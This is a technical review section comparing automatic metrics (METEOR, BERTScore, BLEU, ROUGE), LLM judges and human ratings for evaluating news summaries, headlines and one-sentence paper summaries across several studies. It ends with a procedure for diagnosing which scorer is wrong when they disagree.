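On coverage of the six questions, GPT-4o's and BERTScore's rankings of the Spanish systems are negatively correlated. GPT-4o's ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking and BERTScore's has −0.58, so the correlation between GPT-4o and BERTScore can be at most −0.12. With BERTScore's precision instead of F1, the maximum is −0.32. A summary that answers more questions contains more words with no close match in the reference, which lowers precision.

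The ranking of scorers reverses on relevance. Raters had instructions to mark down padding and phrases such as "Here is the summary", and BERTScore's precision correlated with their grades at 0.74 in Basque and 0.80 in Spanish. GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 0.51 and 0.22. Summary length correlated with the relevance grades at −0.89 and −0.62, so it predicted them better than GPT-4o in both languages and better than BERTScore in Basque. The LLM judges apparently did little to penalise padding, although a program could detect most of it.

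No scorer was good at rating consistency in both languages. The raters agreed poorly on it, with an alpha of 0.44 in Basque and 0.19 in Spanish in the last shared round. The summaries of 30 of the 45 articles in each language had only one rater each. Fluency in Spanish was also hard to rank because the machine summaries averaged 4.82 out of 5.

The open judges did badly except on coverage. Their correlations with human ratings ran from 0.40 to 0.83 on that criterion, but none was above 0.23 on coherence in either language, far below BERTScore's. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters did no better overall than the version with 7 billion. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and weren't trained to judge Basque or Spanish, so newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that an LLM judge doesn't always beat a metric.

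Barnes and colleagues also had people grade the newspapers' own subheads. On the six questions, the subheads averaged 2.80 in Basque and 2.01 in Spanish, compared with 4.69 and 4.34 for the specialists' summaries. Many news datasets use subheads or similar lines as references. A metric that relies on such a reference lowers a summary's score for including information that the raters in this study wanted.

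### Readers with their own questions

In most studies, raters grade a summary for readers in general. For *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 20 people, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates, who asked questions from their own work. For each question, the system retrieved ten abstracts of scientific papers, and two models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each wrote one general summary and one tailored to the reader's background. The reader then compared the summaries in pairs and chose one from each pair. The 140 sessions produced 420 comparisons.

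The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance, to measure how closely each scorer's preferences between summaries matched the reader's. METEOR reached 0.02 and BERTScore −0.03. The LLM judges were no better. Depending on the criterion, the small model Prometheus 7B ranged from −0.15 to 0.16 and Llama 3.3 70B from −0.18 to 0.05. A metric that checks whether the summary can answer questions drawn from the source had the highest alpha, 0.17.

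Cachola and colleagues conclude that neither kind of scorer measures whether a summary meets a particular reader's needs. Their study can't support that conclusion for METEOR and BERTScore, because it had no reference summaries. The researchers instead used the joined titles of the ten retrieved papers, and a list of titles is a poor model of a good answer.

The judges' low figures are more informative, but one possible cause is that the Llama judge favoured its own model's writing. Readers preferred DeepSeek's summaries, which won 73% of the first-round pairings against Llama's, so a Llama judge with that bias would often have chosen the summary that the reader rejected. That could push its agreement below chance. The study also used no judge from the leading proprietary families, so its results don't show how those would perform.

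Before the human study, the team altered existing summaries of scientific papers, 50 from each of four collections, and checked whether each score changed as it should. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the amount of alteration. A negative number means the score fell as the alteration increased.

| Alteration | Desired result | METEOR | BERTScore | Llama judge, overall grade | Prometheus judge, overall grade |
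|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding unrelated sentences | Fall | −1.00 | No figure | −0.14 | −0.37 |
| Lengthening without new information | No change | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortening without losing information | No change | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting for another audience | Fall | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

METEOR reliably detected unrelated sentences but, surprisingly, the LLM judges did not. BERTScore's result is unclear because the paper reports that the score fell at every step but gives no correlation for it.

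In the other three rows, the metrics and the judges moved in opposite directions. The metrics fell because the starting text was the reference itself, so any rewriting made it less similar to the reference. The judges raised their grades whether the rewrite was longer or shorter, so a preference for length can't fully explain the increase. Llama 3.3 70B did all the rewriting, and a preference for machine-written prose would fit the pattern. For lengthening and shortening, the correlations are always −1, 0 or 1, so they show the direction of a change but not its size. The Llama judge's overall grade changed by less than 5% when the summary was shortened.

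Another of the study's results conflicts with METEOR's formula. The researchers rebuilt each summary one sentence at a time and report that METEOR fell as the text became more complete, with a correlation of −0.56. But when a single summary is rebuilt and compared with its full version, precision stays at 1 while recall rises, so METEOR should rise. Perhaps one-sentence summaries, which are complete after the first step, raised the early averages. Whatever the cause, the correlation isn't good evidence that METEOR scores incomplete summaries higher.

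### The features that people and judges share

A metric can agree with a judge because both respond to some simple property of the text. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025) looks for such properties in SummEval's news summaries by correlating measurable features with human ratings of relevance and coherence, and with the ratings of four GPT models. It doesn't test METEOR or BERTScore. The feature closest to these metrics is the similarity between the embeddings of the summary and the source article, which doesn't use a reference summary.

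The feature that best tracked the judgments of both people and GPT models was how predictable the summary is to someone who has read the article. To measure this, the researchers gave a small language model the article and recorded the probability it assigned to each word of the summary. Embedding similarity to the article mattered for relevance, as did the number of words, syllables and difficult words.

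Several of the other strong features are probably length in disguise. One is entropy, calculated from how often each word occurs in the summary:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is a word's share of the summary. If no word repeats in a summary of n words, every p is 1/n and H is log₂(n). A summary of 32 different words has an entropy of 5, and one of 64 has an entropy of 6. Perplexity and the Gini index, also on the list, rise with n too when no word repeats. Sadeghi and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that GPT models judge text by its statistical uncertainty, but a simpler interpretation is that longer summaries got higher ratings. These features would vary much less among summaries of similar length.

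People's ratings of relevance followed features of individual words, while their ratings of coherence followed features of whole sentences, such as readability scores. The GPT models relied on word-level features about equally for both. This may be one reason an LLM judge's coherence grades can rise and fall with its relevance grades when people's don't.

The LLM judges in this study agreed with people only modestly. Spearman correlations for relevance were 0.39 for GPT-4o mini, 0.34 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.20 for GPT-4.1 nano. For coherence, they were 0.20, 0.29 and 0.36, in the same order. Adding a hint to the prompt that named the features people seemed to use raised all six correlations by 0.01 to 0.05. The hint was to consider entropy and perplexity, which the models can't calculate by reading, so it is unclear how it helped.

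### Whether BERTScore improves on METEOR

BERTScore agrees better than METEOR with the LLM judge in ranking systems on long answers, and better with people on coherence and relevance in news summaries. METEOR did better on individual legal answers, on ranking systems by their short legal answers, and on coverage in Basque. The way the two metrics treat length explains much of this pattern. METEOR emphasises recall, which favours fuller texts, so it does well when the judge or the raters value completeness. BERTScore's F1 also counts precision, which suits criteria that penalise padding.

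Choosing among BERTScore's three outputs can matter more than choosing between BERTScore and METEOR. On coverage in Basque, Barnes and colleagues got 0.53 with recall, 0.03 with F1 and −0.40 with precision.

The level of analysis explains only part of the variation in agreement. Averaging over many texts raised BERTScore's agreement with the legal judge from 0.48 to 0.83. But BERTScore's figures in the Basque and Spanish table range from −0.58 to 0.81, even though all of them are at the system level. In that study, the criterion being judged affects agreement far more than a change of level could.

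Results for older metrics are also unstable. According to Oliva and colleagues, one study found ROUGE-1 the weakest version of ROUGE on news summaries, while another found it the best on a different dataset. Two studies of generated text disagreed on whether metrics track fluency better than accuracy. The choice of references can matter too, since results on a benchmark of news summaries changed when freelance writers supplied new ones. A team that wants to know how well BERTScore agrees with its LLM judge has to measure the agreement on its own texts, with the criterion and references it plans to use.

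## What studies of headlines and short descriptions have found

Researchers have compared scoring methods on headlines and one-line descriptions much less often than on summaries. The closest to a side-by-side test is in Luxembourgish, where two teams used the same benchmark, one with an LLM judge and the other with word overlap and manual review.

### An LLM judge for Luxembourgish

*Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* compares 45 LLMs, from a model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each took language exams at six levels, then wrote headlines for 300 news articles and short descriptions for 300 Wikipedia articles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the headlines and descriptions from 0 to 1 on two criteria: grammar and spelling, and adequacy, which means how well the text fits the article.

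The adequacy prompt for headlines has the same flaw as the one for descriptions. It bases the top grade on the reference and the other grades on the article. In the tram story, "City backs airport tram link" can't get the top grade of 1 because it isn't identical to the reference, "Council approves new tram line to airport". Its meaning doesn't depart from the article, so the prompt gives no reason for a low grade either, and the judge has to choose a grade without guidance.

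The judge must also give a lower grade to a headline that is too long, though the prompt sets no length limit. A character limit would have left less to the judge's discretion.

The task format adds to the uncertainty. The judge receives a table with one row per article and a column for each model's output. Its instructions are to grade every cell but return only each model's average, so it may be estimating the averages instead of calculating them. Without grades for individual headlines, nobody can measure item-level agreement between this judge and METEOR, BERTScore or a reader.

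The adequacy grades for headlines varied a lot across the three reported runs. The table shows seven of the 45 models.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Alfred 40B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Phi 3.5 (3.8B) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

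In the first run, the small model Phi 3.5 scored 0.54 below Gemma 2 27B, but in the third it scored slightly above it. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 1B shrank from 0.61 to 0.24. The two weakest models rose while most of the stronger ones fell, which would make sense if the judge used a narrower part of the scale in the third run. New outputs or a different batch of articles could shift a model's average a little, but they are unlikely to produce this pattern.

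Averaging the runs keeps the broad order but hides this instability. Phi 3.5's average of 0.40 is well below Gemma's 0.72 only because of the first two runs. Among the leaders, GPT-4o averages 0.81 for headline adequacy, Mistral Large 0.80 and Llama 3.1 405B 0.79. Those gaps are far smaller than the changes between runs, so they don't show which model writes the best headlines.

The grammar grades were unstable too. Mistral 7B's descriptions got 0.24, 0.77 and 0.65. But the judge did distinguish grammar from adequacy. It gave Llama 3 70B's headlines an average of 0.73 for adequacy and only 0.40 for grammar, which suggests sensible content in poor Luxembourgish. The same model's descriptions got 0.82 for grammar, perhaps because a text of a few words has less room for mistakes. METEOR would not separate the two faults, since neither a misspelt word nor a wrong word matches the reference.

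The evidence for trusting this judge is weak. The researchers checked that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do both tasks well, with few spelling mistakes. A model that can write a good headline can probably recognise one, but readers' grades for even fifty of the headlines would have been much stronger evidence. The models under test also included an earlier Claude, which would benefit if the judge prefers writing like its own.

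### What the language exams add

The exams are an indirect check on Claude's grading, because they have right answers and Claude doesn't grade them. Among the 22 models with up to 15 billion parameters, exam results correlate with Claude's adequacy grades at 0.64 for headlines and 0.65 for descriptions. Across all 45 models, the correlations fall to 0.28 and 0.27.

Most of that fall comes from the 15 medium-sized models, which got good grades for their headlines but did badly in the exams, where none averaged much above 12%. The questions are multiple choice, typically with four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A model that scores 2% has probably failed to reply with only the chosen option, as required. For these models, the judge's grades are probably a better guide to their Luxembourgish than the exams.

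The correlations among small models suggest that the judge can tell a model that barely writes Luxembourgish from one that writes it fairly well. They don't show that it can rank good headlines, which it would need to do to choose between strong systems. Among the eight largest models, exam results correlate at 0.27 with the adequacy of headlines and 0.09 with their grammar, and with so few models neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

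### Word overlap on the same benchmark

The headlines and descriptions come from LuxGen, a benchmark for text generation in Luxembourgish. Plum, Ranasinghe and Purschke introduced it in *Text Generation Models for Luxembourgish with Limited Data* (2025) and scored eight systems with BLEU. The reference headlines come from RTL Lëtzebuerg, Luxembourg's largest public news broadcaster, and the reference descriptions come from Wikidata.

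The researchers fine-tuned six fairly small models on the benchmark's training data, which includes more than 160,000 RTL headlines. They only prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows BLEU scores on the test sets of 13,852 headlines and 2,094 descriptions.

| System | Training on the task | Headlines | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LuxT5-Grande | Yes | 0.213 | 0.110 |
| mT5-base | Yes | 0.182 | 0.023 |
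| LuxT5 | Yes | 0.168 | 0.028 |
| mT5-small | Yes | 0.165 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.048 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| ByT5-small | Yes | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| ByT5-base | Yes | 0.031 | 0.000 |

For headlines, GPT-4o's BLEU score is less than a third of the score of mT5-small, a multilingual model that Google released years earlier. For descriptions, GPT-4o comes second, and Plum and colleagues suggest this may be because it saw Wikipedia during training. The type of text probably matters too. They call the Wikidata descriptions almost labels, and a label has fewer correct wordings than a headline, so a good system matches the reference more often.

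Because BLEU is an incomplete measure, the researchers read 20 random outputs per task from four of the systems. They checked whether each output did what the task required, fitted the article as well as the reference, and was in correct Luxembourgish. GPT-4o almost always wrote correct Luxembourgish, and its content was generally right. Llama 3.1 8B often switched to German partway through. LuxT5 often added details that were not in the article, although its headline BLEU was more than three times GPT-4o's. The researchers concluded that all four systems were much better than their BLEU scores implied.

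This check is small and includes no grades, and the people who did it knew which system wrote each text. But they had also built LuxT5 and LuxT5-Grande, and their finding is more believable because it weakens the evidence for their own models' lead over GPT-4o.

One of their examples shows how an overlap score goes wrong. RTL's headline was "Police sicht no Drogeboss Sebastian Cabrera" (police look for drug boss Sebastian Cabrera). The scores below use METEOR's 2005 formula, with exact matches only, on the Luxembourgish originals.

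| System | Headline, in English | Words shared | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LuxT5 | Thousands of police officers fight drug boss Sebastian Cabrera | 3 of 7 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bolivia: thousands of police officers hunt internationally wanted drug boss Sebastian Cabrera | 3 of 9 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Thousands of police in Bolivia [garbled phrase]: internationally wanted drug boss keeps escaping | 1 of 14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

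LuxT5's headline describes a search as a fight, Llama's is largely in German, and GPT-4o's contains a phrase that doesn't exist in Luxembourgish. METEOR doesn't distinguish between these faults. The scores differ mainly because two of the systems give the suspect's full name, which supplies two of their three matches. If GPT-4o had added the name after "drug boss", its METEOR score would have risen from 0.07 to 0.42 with the garbled phrase still in place. Claude's grammar prompt, however, includes a penalty for made-up words and text that isn't in Luxembourgish.

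Standard BLEU can't distinguish between the three headlines. It multiplies the scores for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a headline that shares no four-word run with the reference gets zero unless the software adjusts for this. Over thousands of articles, the pooled score mostly reflects how often a system reproduces RTL's phrasing, which gives a large advantage to a model trained on RTL's own headlines.

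That advantage is partly real. RTL's editors may well want short headlines in the house style, and the fine-tuned models' headlines were closer to RTL's in length and style. GPT-4o and Llama included more information than the original headlines did, a tendency that the Italian benchmark's journalists also noticed in LLMs. BLEU is useful for a newsroom that wants its own style, although it is a poor measure of whether a headline is accurate or well written.

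Luxembourgish spelling is not widely standardised in practice, so overlap metrics may also fail to match two correct spellings of the same word. Plum and colleagues ruled out BERTScore because they considered that it did not support Luxembourgish. It would probably run, since the paper's own test on Luxembourgish news comments includes multilingual BERT, the kind of encoder that BERTScore uses for most languages, as a baseline. However, checking whether its scores are meaningful would require human ratings in Luxembourgish.

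BLEU can be compared with the judge, Claude, on only two systems, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, because the 45 models that Claude graded do not include the fine-tuned ones. GPT-4o has higher BLEU scores than Llama on headlines (0.048 to 0.036) and descriptions (0.100 to 0.027). Its average adequacy grades from Claude are also higher, at 0.81 to 0.59 for headlines and 0.72 to 0.57 for descriptions. This is very weak evidence of agreement, because two scorers that ignored the texts would agree on a single pair half the time. Comparing GPT-4o with LuxT5-Grande would be more informative, because the smaller LuxT5-Grande has a much higher BLEU score but a judge might well prefer GPT-4o.

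### One-sentence summaries of scientific papers

For very short texts, the choice of reference can matter more than the choice of metric. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collected 35,626 summaries from review articles whose authors add a short note under the most important papers they cite. The notes average 25 words, about as long as a one-sentence news summary. Five open models each summarized the same papers, given the abstract, five examples and the length of the human note.

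Lyu and Ke scored the summaries twice, once against the researcher's note and once against the abstract. For the human baseline in the first comparison, they took papers that several researchers had summarised, used one note as the reference and scored the others against it.

| Writer | Average words | METEOR, note as reference | BERTScore, note as reference | METEOR, abstract as reference | BERTScore, abstract as reference |
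|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 60 | 0.249 | 0.872 | 0.197 | 0.884 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 0.226 | 0.859 | 0.179 | 0.875 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 0.222 | 0.882 | 0.100 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3 235B | 153 | 0.213 | 0.870 | 0.135 | 0.869 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 0.209 | 0.877 | 0.094 | 0.857 |
| Researchers | 25 | 0.216 | 0.882 | 0.064 | 0.841 |

With the researcher's note as the reference, METEOR and BERTScore rank the five models quite differently (Kendall's tau = −0.2). METEOR ranks gpt-oss second, while BERTScore ranks it last. With the abstract as the reference, the two metrics rank the models identically (tau = 1).

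That perfect agreement is not a sign of quality, because both metrics then rank the researchers last. A summary scores well against its abstract by keeping much of the abstract's text, but people condense and reword. About 46% of the words in the researchers' notes do not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. Some of the researchers' new words may reflect facts from the full paper, which the models never saw.

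Much of the remaining effect comes from summary length. The average abstract has 192 words, so a 25-word summary copied from it word for word has a recall of only 0.13, and METEOR's 2005 formula would give it at most 0.14. A 60-word copy could score 0.34. Using the source text as the reference when there are no human-written ones would therefore push a team towards systems that copy more and write longer summaries.

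METEOR's ranking barely changes with the reference (a tau of 0.8 between its two columns), whereas BERTScore's largely reverses (−0.4). METEOR's stability may come from rewarding length, so it doesn't necessarily make METEOR the more robust metric. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, which lead on METEOR with either reference, wrote more than twice as many words as the researchers. Lyu and Ke interpret DeepSeek's high METEOR score as a sign that it chooses the same terms and content as human experts. A simpler explanation is that a 60-word summary has more chances to cover a 25-word note, and METEOR weights coverage heavily. The researchers call for experiments that separate length from quality.

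With the notes as the reference, Gemma 3 has the highest BERTScore of the models, 0.8817, almost the same as the researchers' 0.8824. It was also the only model that kept close to the requested length. If Lyu and Ke used the default English encoder, which gives unrelated sentences an average of about 0.83, both scores rescale to roughly 0.3. The researchers' score against the abstract, 0.841, would rescale to about 0.06, little better than an unrelated sentence would get, even though these are experts' summaries of the same papers.

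Neither metric measures how hard a summary is to read. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the years of schooling a text requires from the length of its words and sentences. It gives about 15 years for the researchers' notes, 16 for the abstracts and 18 to 24 for the models' summaries. A one-sentence summary is meant to save the reader effort, so readers might well prefer the researchers' notes by a wider margin than BERTScore suggests. Lyu and Ke used neither an LLM judge nor readers' ratings, so their study can't show whether this is true.

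### Personalised headlines

A reference headline is more plausibly the right answer when the task is to write like a particular person. In one task from LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, the system gets an article and a profile built from a user's past writing, and the reference is that user's own headline.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, used this task to test differential preference steering (DPS). A language model contains many attention heads, small components that pass information between words. The researchers switched heads off one at a time to find those whose removal made a user's real text less likely. DPS strengthens what these heads contribute while the model writes. They mainly compared DPS with context-aware decoding (CAD), an earlier method that strengthens the influence of the prompt's context on the output.

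The researchers scored the two methods with ROUGE and METEOR on three models. For 100 test cases, they also showed annotators the user's profile, the article and two unlabelled headlines. The annotators chose the headline that better matched the profile while staying relevant, fluent and faithful. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the same kind of unlabelled pair, and it graded each headline from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

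| Scorer | CAD | DPS |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR, Llama 3 8B | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| METEOR, Qwen2 7B | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| METEOR, Mistral 7B | 0.098 | 0.140 |
| Annotators' preference | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2, relevance | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| GPT-5.2, fluency | 4.51 | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.2, style | 3.62 | 3.91 |
| GPT-5.2, match with the user's preferences | 3.63 | 3.93 |
| GPT-5.2, factuality | 4.08 | 4.21 |

ROUGE also scores DPS above CAD on all three models, so the overlap metrics, the annotators and the judge all rank DPS higher. This agreement is weaker than it looks because it concerns a single pair of methods and the human result is close to a draw. DPS won 40 of the 74 headlines that had a winner. If the annotators had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. If the true preference is that slight, a study would need roughly 800 headlines to distinguish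 it from chance.

GPT-5.2's grades also don't match the aim of DPS, which is to make a headline more like the user's own writing. Its largest gain was in relevance (0.48), not in style (0.29) or the match with the user's preferences (0.30). CAD's headlines may have been poorer in general. Alternatively, because GPT-5.2 graded all five criteria together, an overall preference for one headline may have raised all its grades, which Li and colleagues describe as the halo effect.

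The researchers compared human preferences with the metrics only on a task where the metrics already favoured DPS. On another LaMP task, writing titles for academic papers, DPS came last of four methods on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L (which measures the longest sequence of words in common) and METEOR, with all three models. Human preferences on that task would have been more informative, because they would have shown whether readers agreed with the metrics when DPS scored worst.

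Even two overlap metrics can rank methods differently on short texts. When Mistral 7B paraphrased tweets, DPS scored higher than CAD on ROUGE-1 (0.344 to 0.334) but lower on METEOR (0.299 to 0.310). On headlines with Qwen2 7B, DPS had the highest METEOR score of the four methods, but DoLa, a method that contrasts the model's layers, had a slight lead on ROUGE-1 (0.164 to 0.163).

Absolute scores for headlines are low throughout, with METEOR between 0.09 and 0.17, compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for the paper titles. A title usually has to name the paper's subject in technical terms, while a headline writer has far more choice of words. At a ROUGE-1 of about 0.17, a seven-word headline shares little more than one word with the reference, so one extra match can change its score substantially. Averages over thousands of headlines can still be stable, but an editor choosing between two headlines for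 the same story would learn almost nothing from these scores.

### Which scorers have met on the same texts

None of these studies scores the same headlines with METEOR, BERTScore, an LLM judge and human readers.

| Study | Texts | Automatic metrics | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* | Luxembourgish headlines and descriptions | None alongside the judge's grades | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A check that the judge could do the tasks itself |
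| Plum and colleagues | Luxembourgish headlines and descriptions | BLEU | None | The researchers read 20 outputs per task |
| Lyu and Ke | One-sentence summaries of papers | METEOR, BERTScore and others | None | Researchers wrote the references but rated nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Personalised headlines | ROUGE and METEOR | GPT-5.2 | Annotators compared 100 pairs |

The personalised headlines come closest, with three of the four scorers. But the results are averages for each method, so they don't show whether annotators preferred the headlines with higher METEOR scores, or whether METEOR or GPT-5.2 is the better substitute for a reader.

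The headlines that Alam and colleagues had people rate would be a better starting point for a full comparison, but the average rating is so close to the top of the scale that it would be hard to tell a good scorer from a poor one.

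## Finding out which scorer is wrong when they disagree

A low correlation between METEOR and an LLM judge doesn't show which of them is wrong. A developer can usually find out by reading a few dozen of the texts on which they differ most, alongside the source articles, and counting how often each cause of disagreement occurs.

### Reading the largest disagreements

For each article, rank the candidates once by the metric and once by the judge, with 1 as the worst rank and tied candidates sharing their average rank. For n candidates, the rank gap is

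gap = (judge's rank − metric's rank) / (n − 1)

The gap runs from −1 to 1, so it can be compared across articles with different numbers of candidates. Among the four tram headlines graded earlier, "Airport tram link wins city backing" has a gap of 1, because METEOR ranked it last and the judge ranked it first.

The next step is to read the 40 or so items with the largest gaps in either direction. The reader should judge each headline before seeing the scores, the system's name or the reference. Someone who reads the reference first will tend to grade the headline by how closely it resembles the reference, which is what the metric measures. The reader should then look at the scores and assign a cause for the disagreement.

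| What the reader finds | Metric | Judge | Probable fault | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct paraphrase | Low | High | Metric | Score it against a second reference |
| A reference that is poor or stresses another aspect | Low | High | Metric | Grade the reference without labelling it |
| One word that reverses the meaning | High | Low | Metric | Compare the word with the article |
| Extra words that happen to match the reference | High | Low | Metric | Shorten the text and rescore it |
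| Length or polish that adds nothing | Low | High | Judge | Shorten it, or have readers choose blind |
| Text from the judge's own model | Low | High | Judge | Regrade with another developer's model |
| A true fact that the article doesn't contain | High | Low | Judge | Look the fact up |
| A verdict that depends on position | Either | Either | Judge | Compare the verdicts in both orders |
| Two acceptable texts | Either | Either | Neither | See whether two readers also differ |

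When a metric gives a text a low score and the LLM judge gives it a high grade, or the reverse, either could be wrong, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

The counts are rough. If 12 of 40 items are correct paraphrases, the share is 30%, but its 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. A sample this size is enough to spot a dominant cause but not to rank two causes of similar size. The reader should also check a similar number of items drawn at random, because the items with the largest gaps don't show how common a fault is overall and leave out texts that both scorers get wrong in the same way, such as a headline with a false death toll that both rate highly.

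Some disagreements between a metric and a judge are only noise in the judge's verdicts. Zarei and colleagues showed their judges the same pairs of summaries with two prompts that differed only in whether the judge could answer "equal". When a judge picked a winner both times, it picked a different one in 10% to 24% of comparisons. Chance-corrected agreement between their four judges was 0.29 to 0.52 on individual pairs, although the judges ranked the systems similarly overall. Grading the listed items again, ideally with a second judge as well, removes many disagreements that the metric didn't cause.

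### Paraphrases, reversals and length

Paraphrase is a frequent cause of low metric scores because good writers paraphrase a lot. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) hired freelance writers to summarise news articles in about 50 words and compared the results with summaries by an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. In the writers' summaries, 81% of the words also appeared in the article and copied stretches averaged two words, against 92% and twelve words for the model. When the reference is a person's paraphrase, a candidate that keeps the article's terms can be right and still share few words with it.

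When references copy the article, overlap metrics reward summaries that copy it too. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in translation. When researchers paraphrased the reference translations, BLEU scores dropped sharply but agreed better with human ratings. Low scores across the board are therefore not a sign that the references are bad.

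A summary or headline that reverses the meaning usually gets a high metric score and a low grade from the judge, and the judge is then probably right. But judges also make mistakes, and the test by Kumar and colleagues showed both missed errors and false alarms. A developer can measure the problem without human ratings by changing one word in each of 50 accurate headlines so that it contradicts the article, then scoring both versions. A scorer that doesn't give the false version a lower score is wrong.

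Correlating the rank gap with word count can test for an effect of length. A negative correlation means that the metric rewards length more than the judge does, and a positive one means the reverse. The correlation can't show which scorer is right, because whether a longer headline is better depends on how much space the publisher has.

### How far the choice of reference moves the scores

*References Matter* tested the effect of using a different person's summary as the reference. It used three datasets. SummEval has 11 human summaries for each of 100 news articles, GUMSum has five for each of 48 texts in 12 genres, and DUC2004 has headline-length summaries of 489 news stories, most of them with four each.

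They first scored each human summary against the other people's summaries of the same text. The average ROUGE-L score was only 0.25 to 0.29, depending on the dataset. On SummEval, the ROUGE-1 scores of the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of an article differed by about 0.35 on average, while those of the best and worst machine summaries differed by less than 0.20. The comparison is approximate because the two figures use different sets of references, but choosing another human writer seems to change the score at least as much as choosing another system.

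The researchers then tested how much the choice of reference affects the ranking of whole systems. For each article they drew one reference at random, scored every system's output against it, and ranked the systems by their average scores. They did this 100 times and calculated Kendall's tau between each pair of rankings. The table gives the average tau, where 1 means that the choice of reference made no difference. BLEURT is a metric trained on human ratings.

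| Metric | SummEval, 20 systems | GUMSum, 4 systems | DUC2004, 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

On SummEval, METEOR's tau of 0.76 means that it orders about 88% of system pairs the same way under two sets of references, compared with 69% for BLEU. Across the 100 draws, the lowest tau between two rankings was −0.27 for BLEU and 0.41 for METEOR. BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval and GUMSum. The researchers recommend metrics like it when there is only one reference, and METEOR as a compromise that takes less computation.

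BERTScore collapses on GUMSum because the four systems' scores range only from 0.902 to 0.904, even with all the references, so almost any change reorders them. All the GUMSum and DUC2004 figures are also imprecise because four systems make only six pairs.

The DUC2004 result matters most for headlines. Every metric was fairly steady on that dataset, although BERTScore was the least steady of the six. The researchers suspect that the strict length limit explains the steadiness. Two other differences probably contribute: DUC2004 has 489 texts, so chance differences between references average out better, and its four systems were further apart. Their ROUGE-1 scores ran from 0.37 to 0.48, while the same four models scored between 0.36 and 0.38 on SummEval. The result is somewhat reassuring for a team comparing systems over hundreds of headlines, but not for an editor choosing between two headlines.

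Extra references make a metric's rankings steadier. On SummEval, the version of ROUGE that keeps the best score over several references needed five to ten of them to become as steady as BERTScore with one. However, a steady ranking can still be wrong, as a ranking by word count would be. Three students rated summaries of the GUMSum texts, and the metrics' scores for individual summaries correlated weakly or not at all with their ratings, however many references the researchers added.

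### References that are worse than the outputs

A metric can also fail because the reference is bad. The main experiment in the 2023 benchmark still demonstrates this clearly, though it is outdated as a comparison of models, most of which date from 2022 or earlier. Three annotators rated each summary from 18 model set-ups on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 100 XSum articles. They also rated the datasets' own references. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the system-level tau between each metric and the ratings.

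| Dataset and criterion | Rating of the references | METEOR's tau | BERTScore's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 84% faithful | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 out of 5 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 out of 5 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 37% faithful | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| XSum, coherence | 4.13 out of 5 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 out of 5 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

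Both metrics followed human ratings best on the criteria where the references did well. On XSum they were useful for judging coherence, of little use for relevance and slightly misleading for faithfulness. BERTScore had no real advantage over METEOR, which makes sense if the problem is the references, since both metrics compare against them.

XSum's references come from the bolded opening of BBC articles, and the usual version of the dataset removes that opening from the article. A name or number that appeared only there has no support in the remaining text. Gigant and colleagues also cite a finding that 76.9% of XSum's references contain at least one word without support in the article, and the missing openings probably explain part of this. Some of those words may be true, but a system that sticks to the article can't reproduce them, and a system that guesses them gets a higher score.

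Zhang and colleagues tested whether better references would help by rescoring the systems on 50 XSum articles with the freelance writers' summaries as references. The relationship between ROUGE-L and faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. They didn't repeat the test with METEOR or BERTScore, but both depend on the reference in the same way.

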